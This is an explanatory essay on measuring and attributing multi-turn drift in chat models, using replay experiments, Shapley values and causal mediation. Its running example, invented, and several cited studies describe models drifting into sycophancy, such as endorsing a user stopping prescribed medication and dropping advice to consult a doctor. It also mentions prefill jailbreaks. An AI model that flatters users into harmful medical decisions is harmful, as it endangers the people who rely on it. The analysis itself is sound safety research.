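# Dividing responsibility for multi-turn behavioral drift among system prompt, user and model

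## How a long conversation is assembled and what counts as drift

Multi-turn behavioral drift is a change in how an AI chat model behaves as a conversation goes on. A model that handles a risky request carefully in its first replies may go along with the same request many messages later. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) quotes an August 2025 statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. By the time a bad reply appears, the business behind the product, the user and the model have all added text to the conversation. How much each contributed to that reply is partly an empirical question, and the first step in answering it is to establish exactly what the model receives when it writes a reply.

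### What the model receives

A language model continues the text it receives. In a chat product, that text normally starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator, the business or developer that deploys the model. Users usually don't see this prompt. The turns follow, each made up of one user message and the model's reply. To get the reply at turn 12, the product's software sends the model the system prompt, all twelve user messages and the eleven earlier replies, in order and labeled by sender. The model processes all of it again from the start.

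The model keeps nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also uses the word "stateless". OpenAI can store a conversation on its own servers, but it still feeds the earlier text into the model and bills for it as input. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same throughout the conversation.

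A screenshot of a chat is an incomplete record of what the model had to go on, because the model's input can include material that mostly doesn't appear on the user's screen. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and software may feed that reasoning back in at later turns, in encrypted form in OpenAI's case. On recent Claude models, operators can add a new system instruction partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original one. For conversations that approach the context window, the maximum size of a request, OpenAI offers a service that compresses older material into an item people can't read. Some products also carry over a profile of the user from previous conversations. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes experiments in which such profiles produced the largest increases in agreement with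 the user, though text from synthetic conversations, with nothing about the user in it, also made some models more agreeable.

### A running example

In an invented case, an operator runs a companion app whose system prompt asks the model to be warm and to agree with the user. A user is fed up with a medicine their doctor prescribed and wants to hear that stopping it is fine. At turn 1, the model suggests talking to the doctor. At turn 3, after some pressing, it half agrees, saying that the doubts make sense and the medicine may be wrong for the user, but that the doctor should hear about it. The user keeps pressing, and at turn 12 the model fully endorses stopping and no longer mentions the doctor.

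Hengesbach and Winters, working for two American consumer groups, report something close to this in long conversations with five "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI, a role-play platform. One tester played the same fictional patient each time, for roughly 100 to 200 messages. When the patient first raised stopping an antidepressant, one character asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. Fifteen messages later it was praising the patient's bravery, and later still it wrote "Forget the professional advice for a moment." Two of the five characters ended up supporting the plan to come off the medicine. With only one conversation per character, the test shows that the pattern can occur, but not how often, or whether the main cause was the character's instructions, the tester's persistence or the earlier replies.

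### Each reply becomes input

Write S for the system prompt, U₁ to U₁₂ for the user's messages and A₁ to A₁₂ for the replies. The reply at turn 12 is then a draw from a probability distribution:

A₁₂ ~ P( · | S, U₁, A₁, U₂, A₂, …, U₁₁, A₁₁, U₁₂)

Everything to the right of the bar is the context. The model generated the half-agreement, A₃, as its output in turn 3, and A₃ has been part of the model's input on every turn since.

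It also affects the user, who reads A₃ before writing U₄ and can now quote it back. The Character.AI tester's account, STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025), describes a cycle in which messages and replies grew steadily more hostile to the medicine, and the chatbot supplied framings more negative than anything in the tester's prompts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found a similar pattern in real users' logs. The study classed 36.3% of all chatbot messages as containing a reflective summary of what the user had written, and the chatbots commonly went on to extrapolate from that summary and add praise. Chatbots that strongly tend to agree with or flatter their users are called sycophantic. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) builds a formal model in which such a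 chatbot can lead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly into false beliefs. Although the result concerns an idealized user, it makes gullibility less plausible as the whole explanation.

So A₃ affects A₁₂ both directly, through the context, and indirectly, through the nine user messages that came after it. Researchers often test the effect of an earlier reply by changing it in a recorded conversation and replaying the conversation with the user's messages unchanged. This measures only the direct effect, a limit that Li, Li and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*.

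### The model enters twice

"The model did it" is ambiguous in this setup because the model has two roles. It wrote the earlier replies, which are now part of the context, and it is also P, which turns a context into a next reply. This second role is usually called the model's disposition, meaning what training has made it likely to do with any given context. The context and the disposition can vary separately. Replacing the half-agreement at turn 3 with a plain suggestion to call the doctor changes only the context, while giving the original transcript to a different model changes only the disposition.

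In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for up to 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The debates started in a shared region and then separated by model. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's endpoints was larger than the spread of its own. The pattern held when neutral roles replaced the pro and con roles. The study measured general differences in style and content, not harm, so it supports only a modest claim about disposition, that where a long conversation ends up depends partly on which model is reading it.

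One part of disposition is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights. Developers rely on it when they show a model three sample answers and get a fourth in the same format. Eleven increasingly agreeable replies might also work as samples. An Anthropic researcher whom Hengesbach and Winters quote said roughly that, as a conversation grows, "what is natural is swayed by what's already been said", and less by the model's built-in expectations about how an assistant behaves. This explanation comes from someone who works on the models, but it still needs experimental support.

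A message labeled as the model's doesn't necessarily come from the model, either. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. Such text is called a prefill if it is placed at the very end of the input, so that the model continues it as if it were its own. Developers have used prefills for harmless purposes such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject prefills but still accept invented replies earlier in the history. Invented replies can also be part of a jailbreak, which is input designed to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. (The user in the running example isn't attempting one. Wanting reassurance and repeating oneself are ordinary behavior, even if they have some of the same effects.) Researchers also fill the model's turns with text from other sources, often just for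 convenience. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests for socially harmful chatbot behavior such as flattery and invented personal experience. The researchers gave 16 models real conversations in which ChatGPT had written the earlier replies, so a model's score partly reflects how it continues from ChatGPT's replies.

### What counts as drift

Drift here means a change over the turns of a conversation away from the model's initial behavior, or from the behavior its instructions initially called for. These two baselines can give different results. The companion model has plainly drifted from its turn-1 behavior, but if its system prompt asks for agreement, its turn-12 reply is arguably closer to its instructions than its first reply was. Anyone who reports drift therefore has to name the baseline, which varies in published work. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*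 (2026) measures from an assigned role, while *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measures from the user's original goal. The latter paper also separates context drift, where information in the conversation gets lost or corrupted, from alignment drift, where the model departs from intended policies or values. The medicine case mainly involves alignment drift.

Their method shows what it takes to put a number on drift. At each turn t, the model under test and a reference model, GPT-4.1 with the original goal supplied, read the same history. Each assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or fragments of words), q for the tested model and p for the reference, and the drift score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

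D(t) = Σ q · log(q / p)

D(t) is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the tested model gives more probability to continuations that are unlikely under the reference. In an eight-turn writing task and in simulated customer-service conversations, D(t) stayed near a level that differed by model rather than rising indefinitely. Reminders of the goal lowered it, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. These results are decent evidence that drift doesn't always get worse as a conversation gets longer. But the tasks involved tone, format and shopping goals, so they are little help in predicting whether a companion model would stop at half-agreement. And because the reference is given the same conversation, D(t) wouldn't show a shift that both models share.

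A single bad reply is easy to mistake for drift. Models sample their replies with some randomness, so a rare failure becomes likely somewhere in a long enough chat. If a model had an independent 3% chance of a bad reply at every turn, about 31% of twelve-turn conversations would contain at least one, even without drift. Huang and colleagues selected conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one broke a rule. On these, Grok-4.7, the best performer, broke at least one rule in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of single opening messages. They note that part of such gaps arises because each conversation-level check covers several replies. A failure rate that rises with the turn number would be evidence of drift, ideally measured by making the same request early and late in many runs. The change from half-agreement at turn 3 to full agreement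 at turn 12 suggests drift, but one transcript isn't enough to confirm it.

Some changes are **ones the user legitimately asked for**. Someone who tells a chatbot to drop the pleasantries, or to play a character, should get different behavior afterwards. For this reason, Huang and colleagues treat their rules as defaults that an informed adult may override. Such changes can be hard to distinguish from drift even in a controlled experiment. In Dongre and colleagues' writing task, the model is first told to keep a formal academic tone, and later messages ask it to be more conversational. Whether compliance counts as drift or obedience depends on whose instruction takes precedence, which is a question about rules, not probabilities. A rough test for the medicine case is to imagine the user openly asking for the endorsement at turn 1. If the model should have declined then, eleven turns of asking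 don't change that. New facts might, for instance if the user mentions at turn 8 that the doctor has already agreed.

Researchers most often confuse drift with **loss of accuracy in long contexts**. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks such as coding and arithmetic problems and revealed the requirements one piece at a time. Average performance across 15 models fell from 90% to 65%, mostly because results became less reliable from run to run. Li and colleagues still found a gap in newer models, with drops between 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy can also fall simply because the context contains more documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

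These are failures of accuracy. A companion model that by turn 12 has lost track of a heart condition the user mentioned at turn 2 has become less accurate, whereas one that still has every fact available and endorses stopping anyway has drifted. The two share some mechanisms. Laban and colleagues found that models guess too early and then rely on their guesses, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) traces wrong answers to details that a model had invented several turns before. Length by itself may also explain less than people assume. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a study of five small open models, neutral filler of moderate length barely reduced accuracy for most of them, while a few sentences that contradicted the evidence reduced it a lot. Accuracy experiments, including those cited later, help show how earlier text affects later replies, but they don't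 measure how often a model's conduct gets worse.

### Cause and responsibility

In the sense that experiments can test, a cause is something that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. Li and colleagues use "causal" this way, for the change that an intervention produces. An outcome can have many causes. Perhaps any of three changes would have prevented the turn-12 endorsement, namely dropping the operator's request for agreement, the user giving up at turn 5, or the model holding firm at turn 3. The causes' shares of responsibility therefore needn't add up to 100%. It's also possible that the system prompt and the user's pressure would each have been enough alone. Removing either one would then change nothing, and testing them only one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

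Responsibility is about who should answer for the outcome, and it depends on what each party knew, what they could have prevented, and what role they had taken on. In the running example, the user's persistence may be the largest single cause, but few people would hold a patient looking for reassurance responsible for the advice. The company that trained the model wrote none of the messages in the transcript, but it produced the disposition that led the model to respond to them with an endorsement.

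## How replaying an edited conversation separates the causes

Anyone with the full text of the medicine conversation can rerun its last step by sending the model everything it received at turn 12 and collecting a few hundred fresh replies, each from a separate request. The share of replies that endorse stopping the medicine estimates how likely that ending was, given the text. Repeating the process with one part of the text changed gives a second rate, and the difference between the two rates is the effect of the change. Replay suits language models unusually well because the model keeps nothing between requests, so every run starts from exactly the same point, which is impossible in an experiment on a person.

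### Eight versions of one conversation

For a fixed model, the chance of an endorsement at turn 12 is a function r(S, U, A) of the system prompt S, the user's messages U and the model's earlier replies A. To measure each part's effect, an experimenter writes a neutral version of it. In the medicine case, these might be a companion prompt without the request to agree, user messages that ask about the medicine without pushing, and replies that take no side on stopping it. The final question stays the same in every version, because otherwise a low endorsement rate might only mean that the user didn't ask for one.

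Each part is either left as recorded or made neutral, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the conversation. The rates below are invented.

| Parts left as recorded | Share of replays that endorse stopping (invented) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.01 |
| S | 0.02 |
| U | 0.06 |
| A | 0.05 |
| S and U | 0.12 |
| S and A | 0.10 |
| U and A | 0.40 |
| S, U and A | 0.70 |

With these numbers, no part has much effect alone. The model gives an endorsement 6% of the time when the user is pushy but the earlier replies are noncommittal, and 5% of the time when the replies are agreeable but the user isn't pushing. When the user is pushy and the replies are agreeable, the rate is 40%. The operator's request for agreement has almost no effect in a neutral conversation, but adding it to this combination raises the rate to 70%.

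With 200 replays of each version, 1,600 in all, the estimates of 0.40 and 0.70 would each have a standard error of a little over 0.03. Telling 0.02 from 0.01 would take well over a thousand replays of each version. The results apply only to this conversation, however many replays are run, so a claim about companion apps in general would require repeating the procedure on many conversations.

An experiment that edits only one part compares two of the eight versions, but it can still be informative. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday hazards in conversations with images, includes such an experiment on user messages. In 60 pairs of conversations, the researchers edited a single earlier user message so that a risk either remained or was gone, and kept the final request, the images and the model's replies the same. In one pair, a garage has 2.10 m of clearance and the user's vehicle is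 either 2.26 m or 2.00 m tall. GPT-6 Sol went along with the plan in 17.2% of trials with the risk present and in 85.0% with it gone. Across four models, removing the risk raised that rate by 64 to 72 percentage points. Nothing else differed within a pair, so the earlier message caused the difference. In the half of the pairs where the model's earlier replies were bare acknowledgments, the rise was 57 to 66 points, so most of the effect doesn't seem to depend on what the model had said. The experiment tests whether a model notices a danger, though, and wearing a model down over eleven turns may work quite differently.

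### Dividing a joint effect

The effects of changing one part at a time don't sum to the total rise of 0.69 from the neutral conversation to the recorded one. Neutralizing S in the recorded conversation lowers the rate from 0.70 to 0.40, an effect of 0.30. Neutralizing U instead lowers it to 0.10, an effect of 0.60, and neutralizing A lowers it to 0.12, an effect of 0.58. These effects sum to 1.48. Adding S, U or A alone to the neutral conversation gives effects of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.04, which sum to only 0.10.

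The effects of the separate removals add up to more than the total harm because they count joint effects more than once. Most of the harm comes from the pushing and the agreeable replies together, so taking away either one removes nearly all of it, and the same harm is counted in full against both. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case. If a group earns 1 together and any smaller group earns nothing, the group loses the whole 1 when any member leaves, so it can't pay every member what it would lose without them.

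Lloyd Shapley's solution, from the early 1950s, was to imagine the members joining one at a time in random order and to pay each the average of what they add on joining. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random." For n parts, with v(C) as the rate when the parts in set C are as recorded and the rest are neutral, the Shapley value of part i is

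φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that doesn't contain i, including the empty one. With three parts the weights come to 1/3 when i joins first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where it joins second, and 1/3 when it joins last. For the system prompt:

φ_S = 1/3 (0.02 − 0.01) + 1/6 (0.12 − 0.06) + 1/6 (0.10 − 0.05) + 1/3 (0.70 − 0.40) ≈ 0.122

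| Part | Effect when added to the neutral conversation | Effect when removed from the recorded one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.122 |
| U | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.292 |
| A | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.277 |
| Sum | 0.10 | 1.48 | 0.69 |

The main attraction of the Shapley values is that they sum to the whole rise (before rounding). They are also the only division of the total that meets three conditions, set out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). Parts that always add the same amount get the same share, a part that never adds anything gets zero, and the shares for two problems sum to the shares for the combined problem. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the last condition, additivity, means much in general, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as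 the other two". Additivity does have one practical use here. The average of the shares over a hundred conversations equals the shares computed from the average rates, so an analyst can average before or after computing the shares.

Averaging hides differences between patterns. All three of the following invented patterns give S, U and A a Shapley value of exactly 0.23 each.

| Pattern | One part as recorded | Two parts | All three | Rate after neutralizing any one part |
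|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs all three parts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Each part adds the same amount | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Any one part is enough | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The Shapley values are identical whether harm needs all three parts or any one is enough. Someone who wants to prevent the harm still needs to know which row applies, because fixing a single part solves the problem completely in the first case and does nothing in the second. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the parts get equal shares whenever only the full combination has any effect, whatever else is true of them.

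It seems better to report the eight rates and treat the Shapley values as a summary, because the rates also show which effects are separate and which are joint. Of the 0.69 increase in the running example, the parts acting alone account for 0.10. The joint effect of U and A beyond their separate effects is 0.40 − 0.06 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.30. The other two pairs add 0.05 and 0.04, and the remaining 0.20 appears only when all three parts are present. The Shapley value splits each joint effect evenly among the parts involved, so A's 0.277 consists of 0.04 that A produces alone and about 0.237 from its share of joint effects. With 200 replays per version, the 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.06, because it combines the sampling error of all eight rates.

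Kumar and colleagues also object that a Shapley value doesn't correspond to any particular change. An operator deciding whether to delete the request for agreement wants to know what rate to expect afterwards. The relevant figure is therefore the drop of 0.30, not the Shapley value of 0.122, which nobody will observe.

The shares also depend on how the analyst counts the parts. In the pattern where harm requires all three parts, the user's messages get a third of the rise, or 0.23. If the analyst instead counts the user's early and late messages as separate parts, and harm requires both, each of the four parts gets 0.1725. The user's total becomes 0.345, half of the rise, although the conversation and the model are the same. Kumar and colleagues similarly show that including a redundant copy of an input changes the other inputs' shares even when the model's outputs stay the same. This dependence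 on counting is by itself a reason not to read the shares as degrees of responsibility.

### Direct and total effects

The model wrote A in response to S and U, so the three are not independent. If an experimenter neutralizes the system prompt but keeps the eleven recorded replies, the conversation still contains text that the original prompt helped produce.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the general problem with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients who get headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is the difference in outcomes between giving it and withholding it when patients take aspirin as they normally would. Its controlled direct effect is that difference when all patients take the same prescribed amount of aspirin. In the medicine chat, the system prompt corresponds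 to the drug and the model's earlier replies correspond to the aspirin.

Take the pushy user as given. With the recorded agreeable replies in place, the prompt's controlled direct effect is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. With neutral replies in place, it is 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06. For the total effect, one also has to know how the prompt changes the replies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that replies come in only two kinds, that the original prompt leads to agreeable ones in 90% of runs, and that the neutral prompt does so in 30%. Then:

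total effect of S = (0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.12) − (0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.06) = 0.642 − 0.162 = 0.480

Replaying the conversation with a changed prompt but the old replies would have given 0.30. The difference comes from the prompt's influence through the replies.

Pearl also defines natural effects, which let the middle step take the value it would have had under a given prompt instead of fixing it at a chosen value. The natural direct effect changes the prompt but draws the replies as they would have come under the neutral prompt, which gives (0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.12) − 0.162 = 0.132. The natural indirect effect keeps the neutral prompt but draws the replies as they would have come under the original one, which gives (0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.06) − 0.162 = 0.204. These sum to 0.336, which is 0.144 less than the total effect. The difference arises because the original prompt makes agreeable replies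 more common and also makes each one more dangerous, and neither natural effect includes the combination of these changes. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to sum to the total only in linear systems, where such combinations don't occur.

These natural effects are hard to measure in people. A researcher would need to know how much aspirin a patient would have taken without the drug, then give that same patient the drug with that amount of aspirin, and Pearl notes that testing the same individuals twice is rarely feasible. With a model, the experimenter can routinely do the equivalent by generating replies under the neutral prompt, pasting them under the original prompt, and sampling the ending.

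The distinction also applies to Shapley values. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes et al. (2020) show that the common way of computing them, in which the analyst sets each input separately, captures only direct effects. In their example, a model predicts bike rentals from the season and the temperature. If the season matters only because it changes the temperature, the common method gives the season no credit. Their causal version lets a change in one input alter the inputs that depend on it.

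In the medicine case, the choice of method makes a large difference. With the pushy user kept in place, going from the neutral prompt and whatever replies it produces (0.162) to the recorded conversation (0.70) is a rise of 0.538. The prompt's Shapley value is 0.216, about 40% of the rise, if the prompt isn't allowed to change the replies, and 0.390, about 72%, if it is. Two people with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the operator or "the model's own words" mattered more, solely because they chose different methods. Heskes and colleagues also discuss a variant that gives the earliest cause all the credit for its indirect effects. They think the best choice may depend on context, and cite psychological work suggesting that people tend to blame the root cause in a chain of events.

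Users adapt as well, so there is a similar gap between direct and total effects when an experimenter edits one of the model's replies. After changing the half-agreement at turn 3, the experimenter can run the replay in three ways. They can regenerate only the turn-12 reply. They can keep the user's recorded words and let the model rewrite its own replies from turn 4 on, which includes the edit's effect on the model's later text. Or they can let a simulated user respond to the new conversation, which is the only one of the three methods that estimates the total effect. In their large replay study, Li and colleagues used the first method when they replaced the whole reply history and the second when they replaced single replies.

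The two kinds of estimate can have opposite signs. Suppose that replacing the half-agreement with a firm suggestion to call the doctor lowers the turn-12 rate from 0.70 to 0.50 on the recorded user messages. Suppose also that some real users would have taken the advice and dropped the subject, giving a rate of 0.01, while the rest would have argued harder than the recorded user, giving a rate of 0.80. If six in ten take the advice, the average is 0.326, and the firm reply lowers the rate much more than it did in the replay. If only one in ten does, the average is 0.721, and the firm reply raises the rate slightly.

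A simulated user introduces its own assumptions. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), a language model plays the user and bases each message on the assistant's earlier replies, but it also follows a prepared plan toward a harmful goal. This is sensible for testing whether a model resists a determined user, but it would poorly represent the patient in the medicine case, who might well have called the doctor if the model had kept suggesting it. The recorded messages at least came from a real user, and the direct effect is the right quantity anyway for judging how the model responded to the text it had. The total effect matters for estimating what would have happened to the user, though the simulation limits its accuracy.

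### Controls and where they fail

Investigators usually notice a transcript because it ended badly, and that alone makes a rerun likely to look better. If the true rate of endorsement is 0.70, three in ten replays of the unchanged conversation end without one. A single good ending after neutralizing the turn-3 reply is therefore weak evidence that the edit made the difference. To correct for this, the experimenter replays the original text as many times as the edited text and compares the two sets of new runs, ignoring the original ending.

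Replays need to be repeated even when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's choice of words, is zero. Li and colleagues took 60 edits that had shown large effects at temperature zero and ran each three times in total. Only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) every time.

Unedited replays can also reveal an incomplete record. If none of 200 runs ends in an endorsement, the log probably lacks something the model originally received, such as a profile of the user, or the provider has since changed the model. Unedited replays don't help with the side effects of editing, however, and an edit nearly always changes more than the experimenter intends.

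The simplest side effect is a change in length. Replacing eleven 150-word replies with one-word acknowledgments cuts 1,650 words to 11. If the rate then falls, the shorter context might be the reason. Filler of the same length as the original replies tests this, and Li and colleagues found nearly the same average effect with short and length-matched replacements. But they matched the number of space-separated words, not the number of tokens the model processes. Their filler also repeated the word "Acknowledged", which is a conspicuous pattern, and the model picks up patterns from its context.

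*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* used more natural filler, random Wikipedia passages and snippets of code, and ran into a different problem. In one run, GPT-5.2 apologized to the user because its earlier replies "were unrelated garbage text". The researchers retested 96 carried-over errors this way, and all of them disappeared. We shouldn't read much into this, because a false fact can hardly carry over from a reply that no longer contains it, and because the researchers compared the retests with the original errors rather than with fresh replays of the unedited conversations. The medicine case avoids the first of these difficulties, since a reader can tell whether the model endorses stopping the medicine whatever its earlier replies contained.

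No replacement text is completely neutral. A blank reply at turn 3 might read as a malfunction, "Acknowledged" might pass for mild assent, and "please call your doctor" steers the conversation the opposite way. Each gives a different baseline and so a different effect for A. Heskes and colleagues connect this to a psychological theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. Choosing the neutral text means deciding what a normal reply would have been, which data alone can't settle.

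The automated attribution tool in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) draws its replacements at random from small fixed pools, which at least prevents hand-picking. The pool for whole turns includes "Can you summarize the main points we have discussed so far?", which looks innocuous but in the medicine chat would probably lead the model to restate the case for stopping the medicine. It is safer to try several neutral versions and report how much the results vary. The paper also edits passages that shouldn't matter, as a negative control. If swapping an irrelevant phrase changes the rate about as much as swapping the suspect one, the change comes from the editing itself and not from what the suspect phrase said. Small factual edits, like the vehicle height in *DailySafe*, avoid much of this problem, but it's hard to see what the equivalent would be for a user's general pushiness.

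A harder problem is that edited conversations may be unlike anything the model would encounter in use. Kumar and colleagues describe this problem for prediction models in general. If one input is always the product of two others, changing it alone creates a case that can't exist, and the model's output for that case may reveal little about how it handles real ones. The eight-version design necessarily creates such cases. For example, in the version with recorded replies and a neutral user, the chatbot soothes doubts that the user never pressed.

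Models may also notice edits to their words. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained as assistants recognize and react to their own generations. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests eight models by asking them, after a conversation, whether someone had inserted any of their earlier text. A model that treats a pasted reply as foreign might give it less weight than its own. *Thought Branches* (2025) found something like this in models' written reasoning, using test scenarios where a model may turn to blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences the researchers wrote or took from another model mostly had effects near zero, and the model often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Replacements sampled from the same model at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behavior. The finding concerns reasoning rather than conversation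 history, but it suggests that a small effect from pasted text can be an artifact of the pasting.

In the medicine case, the alternative turn-3 reply should therefore come from the model itself. The experimenter reruns turn 3 many times, keeps the runs in which the model still recommends the doctor without conceding anything, and continues from those. This only works if the model sometimes replies that way. Those replies may differ from the half-agreement in warmth or length as well as in substance, so comparing several of them is better than relying on one.

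Even a natural replacement can clash with what the user says next. Suppose the recorded user wrote at turn 5, "You said yourself it may be wrong for me," but the edit removed that statement. The model may correct the user or accept the false claim, and either way the replay now measures how the model responds to being misquoted. *Tokengeist* (2026) gives some idea of how often replays stop matching the recorded conversation. It replays customer-service conversations by copying the user's turns and regenerating the assistant's, keeping the recorded assistant turn if no regenerated one fits closely enough. In 16% to 20% of assistant turns, the researchers had to add an instruction forcing the right type of turn, typically because the model went ahead with an action where the recorded assistant had asked the user for a missing detail. Forcing a fit keeps the conversation coherent, but in a causal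 experiment it could suppress the divergence that the edit was supposed to reveal. Rewriting the user's turn 5 to match the edit creates a different problem, because then both U and A have changed.

### Changing the model instead of the text

All eight rates in the running example come from one model. Because every replay uses the same model, editing the text can't show what difference the model's disposition makes. If another model, given the identical conversation, endorses stopping in 2% of replays instead of 70%, the text wasn't sufficient for the harm, which also required a model disposed to respond that way.

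*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) ran a test of this kind on models acting as agents. The researchers gave each model a prewritten record of earlier steps in which the goal switched at step 16, then measured how far the model drifted. Most models drifted, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and GPT-5.1 showed no drift. With only five runs per model, the exact rates are uncertain, but it is hard to explain by anything in the text why these two showed no drift on a record that made most other models drift. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to every pairing of nine models, with one model writing the early replies and another writing the last.

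Swapping the model adds a complication because the original model wrote the recorded replies in the medicine chat. If the replacement has a lower rate, it might have a safer disposition or just be less inclined to go along with text it didn't write. Giving both models a history written by a third model puts them in the same position, but the conversation is then one that neither would have produced.

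The replay's settings also have to match the app's. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's behavior, such as refusing harmful requests or accepting oversight, before and after a deliberate change to its training. A few hundred tokens of written reasoning before the answer hid most of the change, although the model had learned it. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a replay with reasoning on may be a poor guide to an app that runs with it off. According to the paper, many of a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge scores the model before and after the change. This is less certain in replays with an edited history, because a judge that reads the whole conversation may score an identical final reply differently after the edit.

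Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is also more informative than comparing two companies' products, which differ in too many ways to attribute a gap in rates to any one cause. But neither comparison has a neutral baseline model, equivalent to a system prompt without the request to agree. An analyst who wants to include disposition as a fourth part in the Shapley calculation has to pick a reference model, and disposition's share will depend on how that model behaves.

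## What the system prompt contributes

In the invented replays of the medicine conversation, neutralizing the companion prompt cut the endorsement rate at turn 12 from 0.70 to 0.40, because that prompt includes an instruction to agree with the user. An operator's prompt can also be involved in a failure that it forbids, if it no longer controls the model's behavior. For example, the prompt might have included a rule against encouraging anyone to stop a prescribed medicine, which the model broke at turn 12 anyway.

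Replays can tell these cases apart. Deleting an invitation lowers the rate of harm, whereas deleting a prohibition raises the rate, or leaves it unchanged if the model was already ignoring the rule. To measure how much hold a rule has lost, the experimenter has to delete it at two points in the conversation. In these invented rates, the user asks for the same endorsement either at turn 1 or at turn 12:

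| | Endorsement rate at turn 1 | Endorsement rate at turn 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Rule deleted | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The rule lowers the rate by 0.14 at turn 1 but by only 0.05 at turn 12, so its effect shrank by 0.09. Over the same turns, the rate with the rule in place rose by 0.59. The remaining 0.50 of that rise would have occurred without the rule, so it has to come from the user's messages, the earlier replies and the way the model responds to them. Drift studies usually measure only the top row, which is enough to show that a model stops following a rule, but not how much of the change comes from the rule getting weaker.

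### Attention decay

Later papers still cite *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) for the idea that a system prompt weakens as a conversation grows. The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At every round they replaced the latest incoming message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer, for example on how likely it was to be French. Averaged over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompt less and less. It also gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

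Their proposed explanation involves attention. When a language model writes a token, each of its many attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, and the weights set how much each token contributes to that head's output. If a head spread its weight evenly, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t further tokens would get a share of

P / (P + t)

If weight were spread evenly over tokens, a 500-token prompt would have 83% of it after 100 more tokens and 5% after 9,500. The measured share didn't follow this steady decline. It stayed roughly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, once the other chatbot's message had arrived. Li and colleagues explain this with an idealized geometric model in which the text a model writes stays close to its prompt and text from outside doesn't. If that is right, the user's messages cause most of the drop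 in the prompt's share.

They say that they observed "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay. Two quantities that both fall as a conversation gets longer will be correlated even if neither causes the other, and many other things change over eight rounds. They also took the drift scores from the 70-billion-parameter model but measured the attention shares in a single head of the 7-billion-parameter model, over 12 conversations.

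They then tried raising the prompt's share of attention at every step from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, so a share of 10% becomes about 32% when k is 0.5. The 70-billion-parameter model followed its prompt better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. Extra attention therefore helps, but it might help just as much if decay had played no part in the drift.

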